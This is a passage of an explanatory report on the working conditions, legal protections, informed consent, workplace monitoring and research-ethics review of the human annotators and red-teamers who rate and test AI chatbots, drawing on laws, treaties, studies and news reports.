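In California, an annotator who persuades a court that she is an employee could, in principle, win her unpaid overtime but lose her injury claim. Employees there usually can't sue their employer for negligence and must claim workers' compensation instead. That system pays without proof of fault, but it generally covers a psychological injury only if the employee has worked for the employer for at least six months and her work was the main cause. An annotator who was psychologically injured on a six-week project would normally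 get nothing. An employee can sue, however, if her employer carried no compensation insurance, and a vendor that considers its annotators contractors may well not have insured them.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese group Hitachi, supplies people who rate the answers of Google's chatbot Gemini. Some work for GlobalLogic and others for one of at least seven staffing firms, according to the Communications Workers of America study. The staffing firms' temporary workers get no paid holidays, and their contractors get neither paid holidays nor sick pay.

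In September 2025, almost 250 people lost their jobs on the project. Rojas reports that several workers had complained about unequal pay and asked for better conditions. One of those dismissed, Andrew Lauzon, had joined the Alphabet Workers Union to campaign for sick leave and affordable health care. "They just want docile annotators," he said. GlobalLogic declined to comment. The timing is suspicious, but vendors also cut teams when a client orders less work, and a dismissal this large must have included many people who never complained.

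Google said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, is responsible for employment conditions, and that Google has a code of conduct for suppliers and audits them. US law protects employees who jointly ask for better pay, whether or not they have a recognized union, so the raters had a right that freelancers on Outlier lack. But if Google is not legally their employer, it has no duty to bargain with them, even though its budget largely determines what GlobalLogic can offer.

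### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave its 27 member states until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few, such as Malta and Sweden, already had some of the rules. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, found that eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions fear that some governments will weaken existing protections when they implement the directive, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

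The directive does not mention click workers, as Rojas was told by Leila Chaibi, a left-wing member of the European Parliament who helped to get it passed. But its definition of platform work includes online work, so it should cover an annotator in Milan who takes tasks from Outlier. It probably would not cover someone in an ordinary office with a human manager.

The directive mainly shifts the burden of proof. If the facts show that a platform controls an annotator's work, the law presumes that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. This protects her less than the ABC test, under which she does not have to show control first. National law also decides what counts as control, so annotators in Vilnius and Rome could be classified differently even if they work for the same platform.

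Other parts of the directive help her even if she really is self-employed. The platform has to tell her how its automated systems monitor and judge her, and a person has to make any decision to suspend her account. She can ask for an explanation and contest the decision, which would have helped the Outlier worker who spent three months trying to learn what had gone wrong. The platform also has to declare work in the country where people do it, even when it operates from abroad (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). This matters because labor inspectors can't check on workers they don't know about.

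The directive also forbids platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. This protects annotators from software that guesses their mood, but it may make it harder to find out which tasks make people ill. A vendor that wants to measure distress might have to rely on independent researchers, which would also be better for confidentiality.

An annotator in a country that missed the deadline can't normally enforce the directive against a private platform. She has to rely on existing national law, which may protect her better than it appears to. In 2020 Germany's Federal Labor Court ruled that a man who did small tasks through an app, such as photographing products in shops, was an employee because of how the platform steered his work. The European Commission can also take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million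 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers, but the money goes to the EU, not to the people who went unprotected.

### A global convention

Most annotators live outside both California and the EU. On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions agree on labor standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. It passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained.

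Human Rights Watch lists data labeling and content moderation among the types of online work covered by the treaty, Convention 193. Some of the treaty's protections apply regardless of employment status. Contractors as well as employees should be able to organize and bargain collectively, which would be a considerable change for American freelancers if the United States ever ratified it. Governments must also act to prevent injuries to platform workers' health. The treaty guarantees a minimum wage only to employees, and governments only have to consider extending it to others.

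The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) defines a digital labor platform as a company that uses automated decision-making systems to organize or facilitate paid work. This definition is open to interpretation. Outlier seems to fit it, but Sama's Nairobi office, with its team leaders and monthly salaries, probably did not. When subcontractors operate between a platform and a worker, governments have to specify each company's responsibilities. Governments can also exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers after consulting employers and unions, but they have to explain why.

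The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that a state that ratifies the convention must apply it to people who work on its territory. If Kenya ratified it, an annotator in Nairobi would be entitled to protection even though her platform is based in San Francisco and the United States had rejected the treaty. Collecting money from that platform could still be difficult. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) records that the delegates ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance, and that the convention binds only the states that ratify it. Those states must report to the ILO, whose experts can criticize governments but can't fine companies.

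### Voluntary standards

Companies can offer better terms before a law requires them. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI developers, publishes guidance for companies that buy data work. It recommends paying everyone more than the local living wage, running a pilot before the main project, choosing suitable workers, testing the instructions, and giving workers a way to ask questions. A pilot would show how long a task takes, which could prevent many disputes over time limits. The guidance is sensible, but the Partnership does not inspect the companies that say they follow it.

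Some developers set terms for their vendors. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour and has rules on the wellbeing of people who handle sensitive content. If the $16 applies everywhere, it is more than ten times what Sama's most junior annotators took home an hour. It would help to know which hours count, since an annotator who is paid $16 an hour for 29 hours and works another eight unpaid makes $12.54 an hour. OpenAI said it has strict rules for its subcontractors on safety, fair pay and workers' rights, and acts when subcontractors break them. The developers check compliance themselves or rely on the vendors' word. OpenAI's experience with Sama shows how far a client's understanding of the conditions can differ from the workers' account.

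Researchers at Fairwork, a project based at the University of Oxford, interview or survey workers, read contracts and ask managers for evidence. They then score each platform out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform can't get the second point on pay without earning the first, so bonuses can't make up for wages below the minimum. A low score can embarrass a company, and a developer could refuse to buy from vendors that score below a certain number, but nobody has to act on the results.

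Annotators have also written their own demands. Kenya's Data Labelers Association had about 800 members in late 2025 and was preparing a code of conduct for the big labeling platforms. The code would include an employment contract with fair pay, breaks, freedom to organize, and psychological support for people who see harmful content. The association also wants to end strict non-disclosure agreements. In February 2026, it held one of its largest events in a Nairobi park to sign up members. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told Koebler that he used to label pornography for eight hours a day, then work a second job posing as various characters in sexual chats, and that he developed insomnia and PTSD.

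Eight hundred people have little leverage over platforms that can move the work to another country, and the association has no right to enter an office or see a payroll. It can collect complaints, publicize them and help members sue. The demand for an employment contract is therefore the most important part of the code. If a platform agreed to it, a member with unpaid wages could take her contract to a Kenyan labor court.

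## Can feedback givers give informed consent?

Annotators and red-teamers nearly always agree to their work by clicking a button, but that often falls short of informed consent, which in research ethics requires disclosure, understanding, voluntary agreement and freedom to withdraw. A written contract can help an annotator claim her wages, but her signature does not show that she knew what the work would involve.

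*Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) presents a hypothetical case based on problems that journalists and researchers have documented. A worker accepts an online task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations", which asks her to label the tone of some chats, and finds messages to a suicide hotline. She finishes the task, can't sleep for days, and tells the client that she would never have started if she had known. Qian, Shaw and colleagues asked people who design such tasks how they decide what to tell workers.

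### What task designers disclose

The researchers interviewed 23 designers, 16 from industry and 7 from universities, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most had posted tasks on Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, online marketplaces where clients hire people for short jobs. Each designer talked through a task that contained sensitive content and explained their choices.

What designers told people about a task's content varied widely. One, a data analyst, thought an accurate description of the task was enough. Another wrote only that there might be "sensitive or controversial material". A few named the content and explained why it might upset people, and one warned that the task could cause fear and depression.

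Some designers gave vague warnings, or none, because they assumed that crowdworkers had already seen the worst content on the internet. Others worried that detailed warnings or screening would leave them with too few workers. But warnings are meant to let workers leave if they don't want to do what the task involves.

Designers had a better reason to withhold a warning when they thought it would change the answers. One suggested describing a task as collecting opinions about a computer system when it was collecting concerns about sensitive topics. The worry is reasonable, since in the experiment by Munir and colleagues, a short conversation beforehand nearly doubled the share of posts that people called clearly harmful. But a content warning is much milder than a conversation, and a designer can say that a task includes graphic sexual violence without hinting at how to label it. Qian and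 colleagues note that little research shows that warnings damage data. One designer found that workers gave shorter and vaguer answers after an inadequate warning.

Prolific has a filter that limits a task to people who have agreed to see sensitive content. One academic chose not to use it because the study needed people who were "sensitive to a particular extent". That may be good science, but people who are easily upset most need a warning.

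Designers often found out about distress only when workers complained. One worker told a designer that a task had given him PTSD. Another designer stopped asking for feedback, without discussing it with the rest of the team, because they believed workers would exaggerate their difficulties if they had a place to complain. A third thought that comments about one product would not help with later tasks. On one platform, workers saw the feedback form only if they finished, so designers never heard from anyone who had found the task unbearable and quit. One designer got around a similar problem by making a feedback form pop up when someone tried to leave.

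One designer's employer had a policy on informing workers, but nobody would have faced consequences for ignoring it. At another company, a quality department reviewed every task before workers saw it, but this seems to have been unusual.

These designers had volunteered to talk about their work with sensitive content, so they may be more careful than most. Few worked in the large commercial operations that supply the leading AI developers. The interviews are therefore good evidence of why designers fail to warn people, but not of how often they fail to.

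### Secret clients and unpredictable content

Workers may also want to know who will use their work and for what. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), an announcement from the Vienna privacy group noyb, names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government as Scale AI customers. One of its linked sources is a news story about a leaked database, which suggests that it can be hard for outsiders to learn about Scale's projects.

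What their work is used for could matter a great deal to some workers. Rijo (2026) mentions in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that the US Department of War raised the ceiling of its agreement with Scale from $100 million to $500 million in May 2026. Outlier's freelancers don't necessarily do military work, but a freelancer who objects to such work can't be sure of avoiding it if she doesn't know the client. Developers have a legitimate interest in hiding that they are testing an unreleased model, but they could still tell workers whether a task is for a safety filter, a commercial chatbot or a weapons program without naming the company.

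Nobody can fully disclose in advance what content feedback givers will see, because a chatbot's answers are unpredictable and red-teamers are looking for faults that nobody has found yet. Tasks can also vary. According to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier's freelancers look for grammatical errors as well as violent content. Someone's agreement to join a platform like this is very little evidence of which tasks they would accept.

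Non-disclosure agreements make the problem worse by limiting what workers can say afterward. The Tynan Files, a newsletter, contacted five people who listed Outlier on LinkedIn. Two replied, and both said their contracts forbade them to tell anyone what they had done. Two replies are too few to show how common such terms are, but Kenya's Data Labelers Association objects to them.

These agreements also leave the next worker less informed. A crowdworker in a later study by Qian and colleagues valued reviews because they let other people know what a task contains, but someone who has promised to keep quiet can't write a review. A narrower agreement could protect the client's name, prompts and model while letting workers describe the type of content, the working conditions and how the job affected them. It should certainly let them talk to a therapist or a lawyer.

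Some contracts also restrict workers' legal options. SOMO cites a 2024 Intercept Brasil investigation that found that a platform used by Google required workers to give up their right to collective legal action. A worker who accepts such a term before her first task can't know what claims she might later want to bring.

### What workers want to know

For that later study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, the researchers held hour-long sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three employees of crowdsourcing platforms. They met each participant separately so that workers could speak freely about clients. Participants described tasks they had posted, done or managed, then criticized and changed mock-ups of warnings and filters.

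Workers generally wanted specific information, such as what the images would show. They learned little from the usual label, "sensitive content", because people understood it so differently. One designer thought it meant private information about workers, while another compared it to Netflix's warnings about nudity and violence. One task upset a worker even though its designer apparently saw nothing sensitive in it.

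A platform executive suggested telling people the probability of exposure, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain type of harmful content. This would be an improvement, but a per-item figure could mislead people. Someone who labels 200 items, each with an independent 1% chance of being harmful, has an 87% chance of seeing at least one harmful item (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A warning should give the risk for a whole session and include an example of the worst material.

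Even with good information, people may not know how they will react. One worker realized only after seeing a violent fight that they never wanted another task in which someone gets hurt. Another had become used to harmful content, which makes it harder to notice when the work is doing damage. A client could partly address this by paying people to try a few typical items and then asking again whether they want to continue.

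The study included only 26 designers and workers, and 21 of them came through referrals, so many may know each other and think alike. The researchers acknowledge that they probably heard too much from people who had stayed in this kind of work. People who left after a terrible experience might have asked for much stronger protections.

### Do content warnings protect people?

Content warnings may not help people prepare for upsetting material or avoid it. *A meta-analysis of the efficacy of trigger warnings, content warnings, and content notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2024) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that warnings had no effect on how upset people felt when they saw the material, and made them more anxious beforehand. Warnings did not reliably lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances people were more likely to choose it.

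An employer therefore shouldn't count a warning label as a mental health measure alongside limits on hours and access to a therapist. The results also suggest that designers worry too much that warnings will scare workers away. But the research on warnings has mostly involved students and social media users, who had different reasons to stay or leave. Warnings could be even less effective for paid workers, who lose money by avoiding a task, though workers who can choose another task at the same pay might use warnings more than students do.

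People's reactions can also differ widely from the average. A warning may do nothing for most workers and still matter a lot to someone whose brother killed himself last year. She is entitled to know what she is agreeing to, even if the warning makes her nervous and does not make the text less upsetting.

### When people need the money

Warnings are of little use to someone who can't afford to turn the task down. Critics of this kind of work argue that people who need the income haven't really consented. The Kenyan annotators at Sama could have quit, but they told the company that they supported their families by labeling disturbing text. A crowdworker told Qian and colleagues that many people don't care whether a task is sensitive and just want to get paid.

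But the lack of a good alternative can't be enough to invalidate consent. Someone with appendicitis has no good alternative to surgery, but she can still consent to it. Refusing to offer risky work also harms people who would have taken it. When Sama canceled its project for OpenAI, for example, its annotators lost their bonuses or their jobs.

The terms of the work are a better target for criticism. A surgeon can't choose to make appendicitis less dangerous, but a client can usually warn annotators, limit their hours and pay for therapy. If annotators accept the job without these protections because they are poor, their consent may be genuine, but the client may still be exploiting them. Such exploitation is mainly a reason to improve the job, and a reason to abolish it only if the work would remain too dangerous on any terms the client could offer.

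Ethics boards also worry about paying people too much. An undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it leads someone to ignore a risk she would otherwise take seriously, or to hide a reason why she shouldn't take part. Suppose a task about sexual violence pays $50 an hour and excludes people with PTSD. A survivor who needs the money might conceal her diagnosis. But the offer isn't undue just because people would refuse the same task at $15. They may still weigh the risks sensibly, as nurses do when they accept night shifts for extra pay.

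Several task designers feared that a bonus for disturbing content would attract people who are sensitive to such content. One proposed paying the bonus without advertising it. That might reduce the temptation, but it would hide the full pay from workers, who need to know it before deciding whether to take the task.

At present, low pay is a more realistic concern. One worker in the study earned $12.50 an hour for this work, and several thought $30 to $50 would be fair. A designer suggested that platforms charge 2% to 5% more for such tasks. If the worker received the whole increase, she would earn an extra 25 to 63 cents an hour, which is unlikely to make anyone ignore a warning.

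The platform executive also suggested letting workers choose between one harmful question and five harmless ones for the same pay. This would at least give them an alternative, provided the platform had enough harmless work. But the choice would be less free for workers with little time. A parent with half an hour before school ends would find it much harder to turn down the harmful question than someone with the whole afternoon free.

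### What happens when someone stops?

One designer in *Locating Risk* assured workers that they could leave at any time without any negative effect, but they would get no pay if they did. Such a rule puts the most pressure on people who are nearly finished. Suppose a one-hour task pays $20 and a worker wants to stop after 45 minutes. If the client pays only for completed tasks, the worker gets $20 for staying another 15 minutes and nothing for leaving, so those minutes effectively pay $80 an hour. If the client pays by the minute, the worker gives up only $5 by leaving.

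In the design sessions, several workers asked for partial payment when they leave a task early. One recalled a task that became more and more stressful and said they had "no option than to complete it". A designer agreed that partial payment was reasonable, since they would still use answers from people who left early. Some workers might start tasks just to collect the partial payment, but a client can limit this by paying only for the items each worker completes.

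Workers also worry about their reputation. Platforms score workers on the quality of their work, and Qian and colleagues explain that these scores affect which tasks they can get and what they earn. A worker who abandons a disturbing task may fear the software will treat her as unreliable. Scale AI told AFP that its workers can stop a task at any time. For this to be a real right to withdraw, a platform would also have to pay for the time already spent and leave the worker's score unchanged.

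If an annotator withdraws consent before training, the developer can delete her labels. Once it has trained a reward model on them, it would have to retrain that model, and then the chatbot, to remove their influence completely. Academic researchers face a similar problem, and US guidance generally allows them to keep data they collected before a subject withdrew. Keeping the data is acceptable for most rankings of chatbot answers, which reveal little about the annotator. But a red-teamer who used her own experience of abuse to write prompts has a much stronger reason to withdraw them. Developers could give such people a couple of weeks to change their minds before using the data.

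### Consent to being watched

Platforms collect workers' answers and also data about the workers themselves. On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, each concerning one Outlier worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to the complaints, Scale has no main office in the EU. Rijo explains that without one, no single regulator takes the lead, and the four could reach different conclusions.

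noyb alleges that outside companies' tracking software ran while people worked. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) gives some details. The Dutch complaint says that one worker's computer connected to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies on May 22, 2026. The French complaint alleges that one analytics tool, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing. If that is true, the records could include whatever a worker types into a chatbot during a disturbing task.

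The complaints also object to repeated identity checks by the company Persona, which involve government documents and video of the worker's face. noyb says four workers asked Scale for their personal data and got no answer. The GDPR normally gives companies a month to respond. Workers need this information to decide whether to keep using the platform.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. The company said it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. Popular AI reports that Scale also said it does not sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

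Outlier also has a screen-monitoring tool, which is separate from the trackers in the complaints:

| | What it collects | What choice workers have |
|---|---|---|
| Web trackers | Allegedly identifiers, page details, cursor movements and typing | Disputed: Scale says workers consent |
| Identity checks | Identity documents and images or video of the face | noyb says workers must accept them to earn money |
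| Screen monitoring | An image about once a minute, and sometimes video | They can refuse, but can't do paid sessions on projects that require it |

An eight-hour day of monitoring would produce about 480 images, which can include private messages on the screen. Scale says it normally deletes the images after seven days. In severe cases, a single image can lead to suspension or withheld pay.

Scale says in its notice on screen monitoring that its legal basis under the GDPR is "legitimate interests" rather than consent, which means that the company's needs must outweigh the effect on workers' rights. This is probably the more honest basis, because European regulators have long doubted that workers can freely consent to monitoring by the company that pays them. Legitimate interests may not be enough for the other tools. The GDPR generally requires explicit consent or another narrow exception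 before a company can use biometric data to identify someone, and EU rules usually require consent for trackers that a website does not strictly need.

Scale has good reasons to check who is working, because clients pay for human judgment and a freelancer could rent out her account or copy answers from a chatbot. But it is hard to see how sending data to LinkedIn or TikTok would prevent either. Outlier's privacy policy at least partly discloses the practice, saying that it shares personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. However, a worker who has read about the practice has not necessarily agreed to it, especially if she can refuse only by giving up the work.

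Mercor, another platform that supplies people to train AI, faces lawsuits filed in 2026 over its handling of contractors' data. Consent does little to protect workers from careless handling, because they can't inspect a company's security before they upload a passport. Outlier's policy lets it keep identity-verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the platform. Deleting the scans soon after each check would protect workers better than having them sign another consent form.

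## Does research ethics review apply to feedback givers?

An ethics board would normally object to vague warnings, or to a rule that people who stop early get no pay. Whether a board ever sees a project depends, in the United States, on how it fares under the Common Rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1991 and revised in 2017. The rule raises five questions:

1. Does the institution have to follow the rule?
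2. Is the project research?
3. Is the information about the person who supplies it?
4. Is the study exempt?
5. Who gets to decide that it is exempt?

A project can drop out at any of the first four, and most commercial feedback work drops out at the first.

### Who has to follow the rule?

The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct, support, or regulate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). A private developer that spends its own money is normally outside the rule, even if the work is unpleasant. The developer has to follow the rule for any of its studies that a federal agency funds, and it can also agree to follow the rule voluntarily.

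Universities review more research than the government requires. The essay *Do you need permission from the government to do independent research?* (2025) explains that an institution must file a written assurance before it receives federal research money. In that assurance, it can promise to apply the Common Rule to all its research, whoever funds it. MIT and the University of Michigan have not made that promise, but their own policies require review of privately funded studies. The essay suggests that universities worry about negligence suits, because a university that skips review when nearly all others require it may look careless in court.

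A Michigan professor with a grant from a private foundation has to follow her university's review policy when she runs a study on crowdworkers. A nearby company can run the same study without ethics approval. It may still need approval to publish the results, since many scientific journals require it, and in most states it can seek that approval from an independent board.

### State laws that reach private companies

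Maryland's statute, reproduced in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* (2025), requires all research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds it. The state's attorney general can ask a court to stop a study that breaks the law, unless a federal agency has decided that the matter doesn't need investigating. Anyone can also request the minutes of an IRB's meetings, which the board must supply within 30 days with confidential material removed. An annotators' association could use the minutes to find out what a developer had told the board about the risks.

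But Maryland uses the federal definitions of "research" and "human subject". When the legislature passed the bill, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) also advised the governor that the federal exemptions would still apply. Questions 2 to 5 therefore apply to a company in Baltimore just as they do to a university. The statute doesn't specify where an online study takes place, so it is unclear whether someone in Baltimore who labels text for a company in San Francisco is protected.

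New York's law seems stricter in some ways. It requires written consent, recognizes psychological injury, and makes private institutions set up review committees, according to the text in St. Lawrence University's *New York State Public Health Law*. However, New York State Senate's *Section 2441 Definitions* limits "human research" to studies with a physical or psychological intervention "upon the body of the subject". Drawing blood clearly qualifies. Paying someone to read descriptions of torture may be a psychological intervention, but it is hard to see how it acts upon the reader's body. The 2025 essay therefore goes too far when it says New York requires review of all research on human subjects.

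A court might read the phrase broadly, because otherwise the word "psychological" would have very little effect. But the law protects people whose risk rises above that of daily life, and it seems to count the recognized risks of their occupation as part of daily life. A data vendor could still argue that disturbing text is a recognized risk of annotation.

Virginia may offer annotators the most protection. The Code of Virginia's *Human Research* chapter covers any firm or corporation, and requires a review committee and, in most cases, witnessed written consent. Its definition of research is close to the federal one, but it doesn't define "human subject", so an annotator could arguably be one. It exempts most surveys and interviews, and anything exempt under the federal rule.

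None of this helps much in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI are based. The essay found that California has some extra rules on human research, but none requires IRB approval for all of it. The essay also found no case in which anyone was prosecuted for ignoring IRB requirements, so even the stricter state laws may have little effect on companies that don't know about them.

### Is training a chatbot research?

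The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A professor who collects labels to test a new training method is doing research, but a company that collects them to improve its own chatbot can say it is developing a product.

This definition doesn't mention who employs the researcher, so *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the ethics of crowdsourcing in language research, is not quite right to say that industry studies fall outside it. Industry studies usually fall outside the rule because of their funding. The difference matters in Maryland, where the rule applies regardless of funding and a company would have to show that its project isn't research at all.

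That could be difficult if a court accepted the advice of the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel that advised the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) considers the argument that collecting data just to train or test an algorithm isn't research. The committee accepted this argument for algorithms whose makers apply them only to the original dataset. It thought an algorithm meant for new data or a wider public, as every commercial chatbot is, should get the same oversight as a new diagnostic test.

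Shmueli and colleagues point out that publication is not part of the definition, though researchers sometimes assume that a study needs review only if they publish it.

### Information from a worker or about her

Most arguments about annotators concern the definition of a human subject. Under the Common Rule, this is a living individual "about whom" a researcher either

- obtains information through intervention or interaction, and uses, studies or analyzes it; or
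- obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information.

An intervention changes something about the person or her surroundings, while an interaction can be just communication. Sending an annotator a task and getting her labels back is an interaction, and training a model on the labels counts as using them. She would therefore be a human subject if the definition did not also require the information to be about her.

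*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) gives the fullest analysis of that word. It starts with studies in which crowdworkers clearly are human subjects. In one of Kaushik's experiments, some workers wrote questions about a passage for 15 cents each, while others got an extra 15 cents for every question that fooled a model. The researchers compared the two sets of questions to learn how each setup affected the workers' behavior. Another team asked each worker for seven truths and seven plausible lies, along with details such as age and gender, and analyzed how deception varied with those details. Both studies produced findings about people like the workers.

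Suppose a researcher pays a woman to mark the nouns and verbs in 500 sentences and trains a model on the results. The researcher may know a few things about her, such as where to send her payment, but analyzes only her labels, which are information about the sentences rather than about her.

Kaushik and colleagues support this reading by comparing crowdworkers with researchers, who often label small datasets themselves. One team highlighted the passages that justified each label in a set of documents, and another team later hired crowdworkers to do the same task. How we classify an activity should depend on the activity, not on who does it, so the researcher and the crowdworker are either both human subjects or both part of the research team.

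One could object that union members and non-members may do identical work and still have different rights. Kaushik and colleagues reply that a prior agreement can change what a worker is owed without changing her work.

Symmetry doesn't show which of the two categories is right, so they add three considerations. Researchers who label their own data don't seem to be experimenting on themselves. Their labels help build the study's instruments and are not the evidence it analyzes. And if supplying useful information were enough to make someone a human subject, every member of every research team would be one, including the assistant who records the temperature in a chemistry lab. They conclude that ordinary labeling is labor, and that employment and workplace safety rules should protect the people who do it.

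This seems right for nouns and verbs, but less convincing for the comparisons used in RLHF. A researcher can mark the nouns in an annotator's place, but can't report which of two stories the annotator prefers. OpenAI's labelers often disagreed about such choices, so the choices seem to be at least partly information about people. Kaushik and colleagues could answer that the developer wants to know which story is better and treats disagreement as noise. That is a fair description of many projects, but not of one that compares how liberals and conservatives rank the same answers.

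Their remedy, labor law, is also weaker than their reading of the rule, because it does little for a freelancer in Texas or a contractor in Nairobi. Relying on it often leaves workers with no protection, though that doesn't make labeling an experiment.

### The case for asking a board anyway

Shmueli and colleagues think crowdwork often needs at least an initial look from an IRB. Kaushik and colleagues cite them as holding that all crowdworkers are human subjects, but Shmueli and colleagues are more cautious than that. They call some cases a "gray area" and worry that a blanket rule would put university researchers at a disadvantage to companies.

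They mainly argue that labels can reveal a lot about the labeler. What someone counts as hate speech may indicate her politics, and a story she writes from a set of pictures may reveal more. Platforms also give researchers information they didn't request. Amazon Mechanical Turk, for example, shows them how long each worker took.

Amazon Mechanical Turk gives every worker a permanent 14-character ID, linked to an account with her name and bank details. Earlier research found that a web search for the ID could lead to her Amazon product reviews, and from there to her identity. Shmueli and colleagues therefore class worker IDs as identifiable private information, so a study that collects them needs an initial review even if the task is only marking nouns.

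Storing workers' IDs probably doesn't make the workers human subjects, although that is a natural reading of the text. Universities also hold the names and bank details of their laboratory assistants, and nobody thinks that makes the assistants human subjects. The drafters presumably meant information that researchers gather for the study, not for payroll. Researchers can also avoid the problem by storing only codes that they can't trace back to the original IDs. They should do this anyway to protect workers' privacy, but it doesn't change how workers feel after three hours of violent text.

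Universities answer this differently. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College, which says that interviews about things, products or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may not count as human subjects research. Loyola University considers only whether researchers will present or publish the data and whether they interact with participants through methods such as surveys or assessments, not whom the information is about. Shmueli and colleagues quote the University of Washington, which says that when researchers ask people what they think about something, the information is usually about those people.

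An annotator who ranks two chatbot answers would therefore probably count as a human subject at Washington and Loyola but not at Whittier, even though all three universities are interpreting the same sentence. Some other universities avoid the question by sending every crowdsourced study to the IRB as a precaution.

### Exemptions, and who grants them

Research on human subjects doesn't always need a full review. One exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance and respond in speech, in writing or on a recording. Researchers can qualify by recording the answers so that nobody can readily identify the participants, or by showing that disclosing the answers couldn't reasonably harm them, for instance by making them lose a job. Shmueli and colleagues expect the vast majority of crowdsourced language tasks to be exempt.

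Under the regulation, a benign intervention must be brief and harmless, and the researcher must have no reason to expect people to find it offensive or embarrassing. Labeling disturbing content, such as graphic accounts of rape, does not qualify. A board can still use a faster procedure if the risk is "minimal", which means no greater than in daily life or a routine psychological test. Shmueli and colleagues think sensitive content may exceed minimal risk too. A full board would then have to weigh the risk, and the regulation would require additional safeguards for participants who are economically disadvantaged, as many annotators are.

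Researchers should not grant themselves an exemption. Kaushik and colleagues say that only an IRB can certify one, which is slightly too strong. The Maryland Attorney General's letter quotes federal advice from 1995 that lets each institution choose who decides, provided they know the regulations well and are not the investigators. In practice, a researcher who is sure her study is exempt still has to describe it to someone else. The 2025 essay criticizes this requirement for making exempt research not really exempt. But the form is usually short, and a researcher who needs many labels quickly is a poor judge of whether the work will upset people.

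The same concern applies to the earlier decision about whether a study has human subjects at all. The rule is more relaxed here, since it doesn't require anyone to confirm that a study has none. A researcher who decides that her annotators are workers rather than human subjects may never contact the review board, and few published papers on crowdsourced language data mention a review or exemption.

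### Two loopholes

Kaushik and colleagues describe two ways a study can avoid review without changing what its workers do or what researchers learn about them.

Research on crowdworkers may avoid ethics review if one team releases the data and another uses it to study the workers. In 2018, a team paid crowdworkers to write sentences for a dataset about logical inference, trained a model on it, and published the dataset with anonymized worker codes. Two other teams released question-answering datasets in the same way. None of the three teams analyzed the workers, so their studies may not have needed review. Geva and others then used these datasets to study the workers. They tested whether models trained on some workers' writing also did well on other workers' writing, and trained a model to recognize who had written what. They had never interacted with the workers and had no identifiable information,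 so they may not have needed review either. If one team had done all of this, the Common Rule would have required an IRB to review it.

Researchers often reuse old data, and usually someone has already looked after the people it came from. Hospital records come from treatment governed by medical ethics, and data from an earlier psychology study usually went through that study's IRB. With crowdsourced datasets, nobody may ever have checked how the researchers treated the workers. Removing names protects the workers from being identified, but it doesn't address any harm from the material they had to read.

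A single team can use the other loophole. Suppose researchers want to collect chatbot conversations and find out which workers are best at manipulation. They write a first protocol in which they collect everything but analyze only the chatbot's replies. They then remove the names and write a second protocol to analyze the workers, using the existing, now anonymous dataset. Each protocol might pass without review, even though the combined study would need it.

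To close the first loophole, Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the definition, so that it covers a researcher who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" the information. A team that planned to publish data others could use to study the workers would then need approval before collecting it. Later users of the data would not need approval unless they tried to identify people.

A strict board could arguably reach the same conclusion already, since publishing a dataset is one way of using it. The amendment would at least make the answer the same everywhere. But many harmless datasets include worker codes, so boards would receive a lot of extra forms. Some teams would probably delete the codes to avoid the paperwork, and then nobody could run checks like Geva's, which show when a model has learned the habits of a few annotators rather than the task.

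The amendment doesn't stop a team from splitting its own study, because that team releases nothing. To address this, Kaushik and colleagues propose that boards review a whole portfolio, a term from drug development for a series of studies with common objectives. The board would ask what the team intends to learn from the data across all the studies. But machine learning researchers often think of their questions after they have the data, so even an honest team may not know at the start that it will later want to study its workers. Portfolio review would therefore have to require researchers to return to the board when their questions change, and the board would mostly have to trust them to do so.

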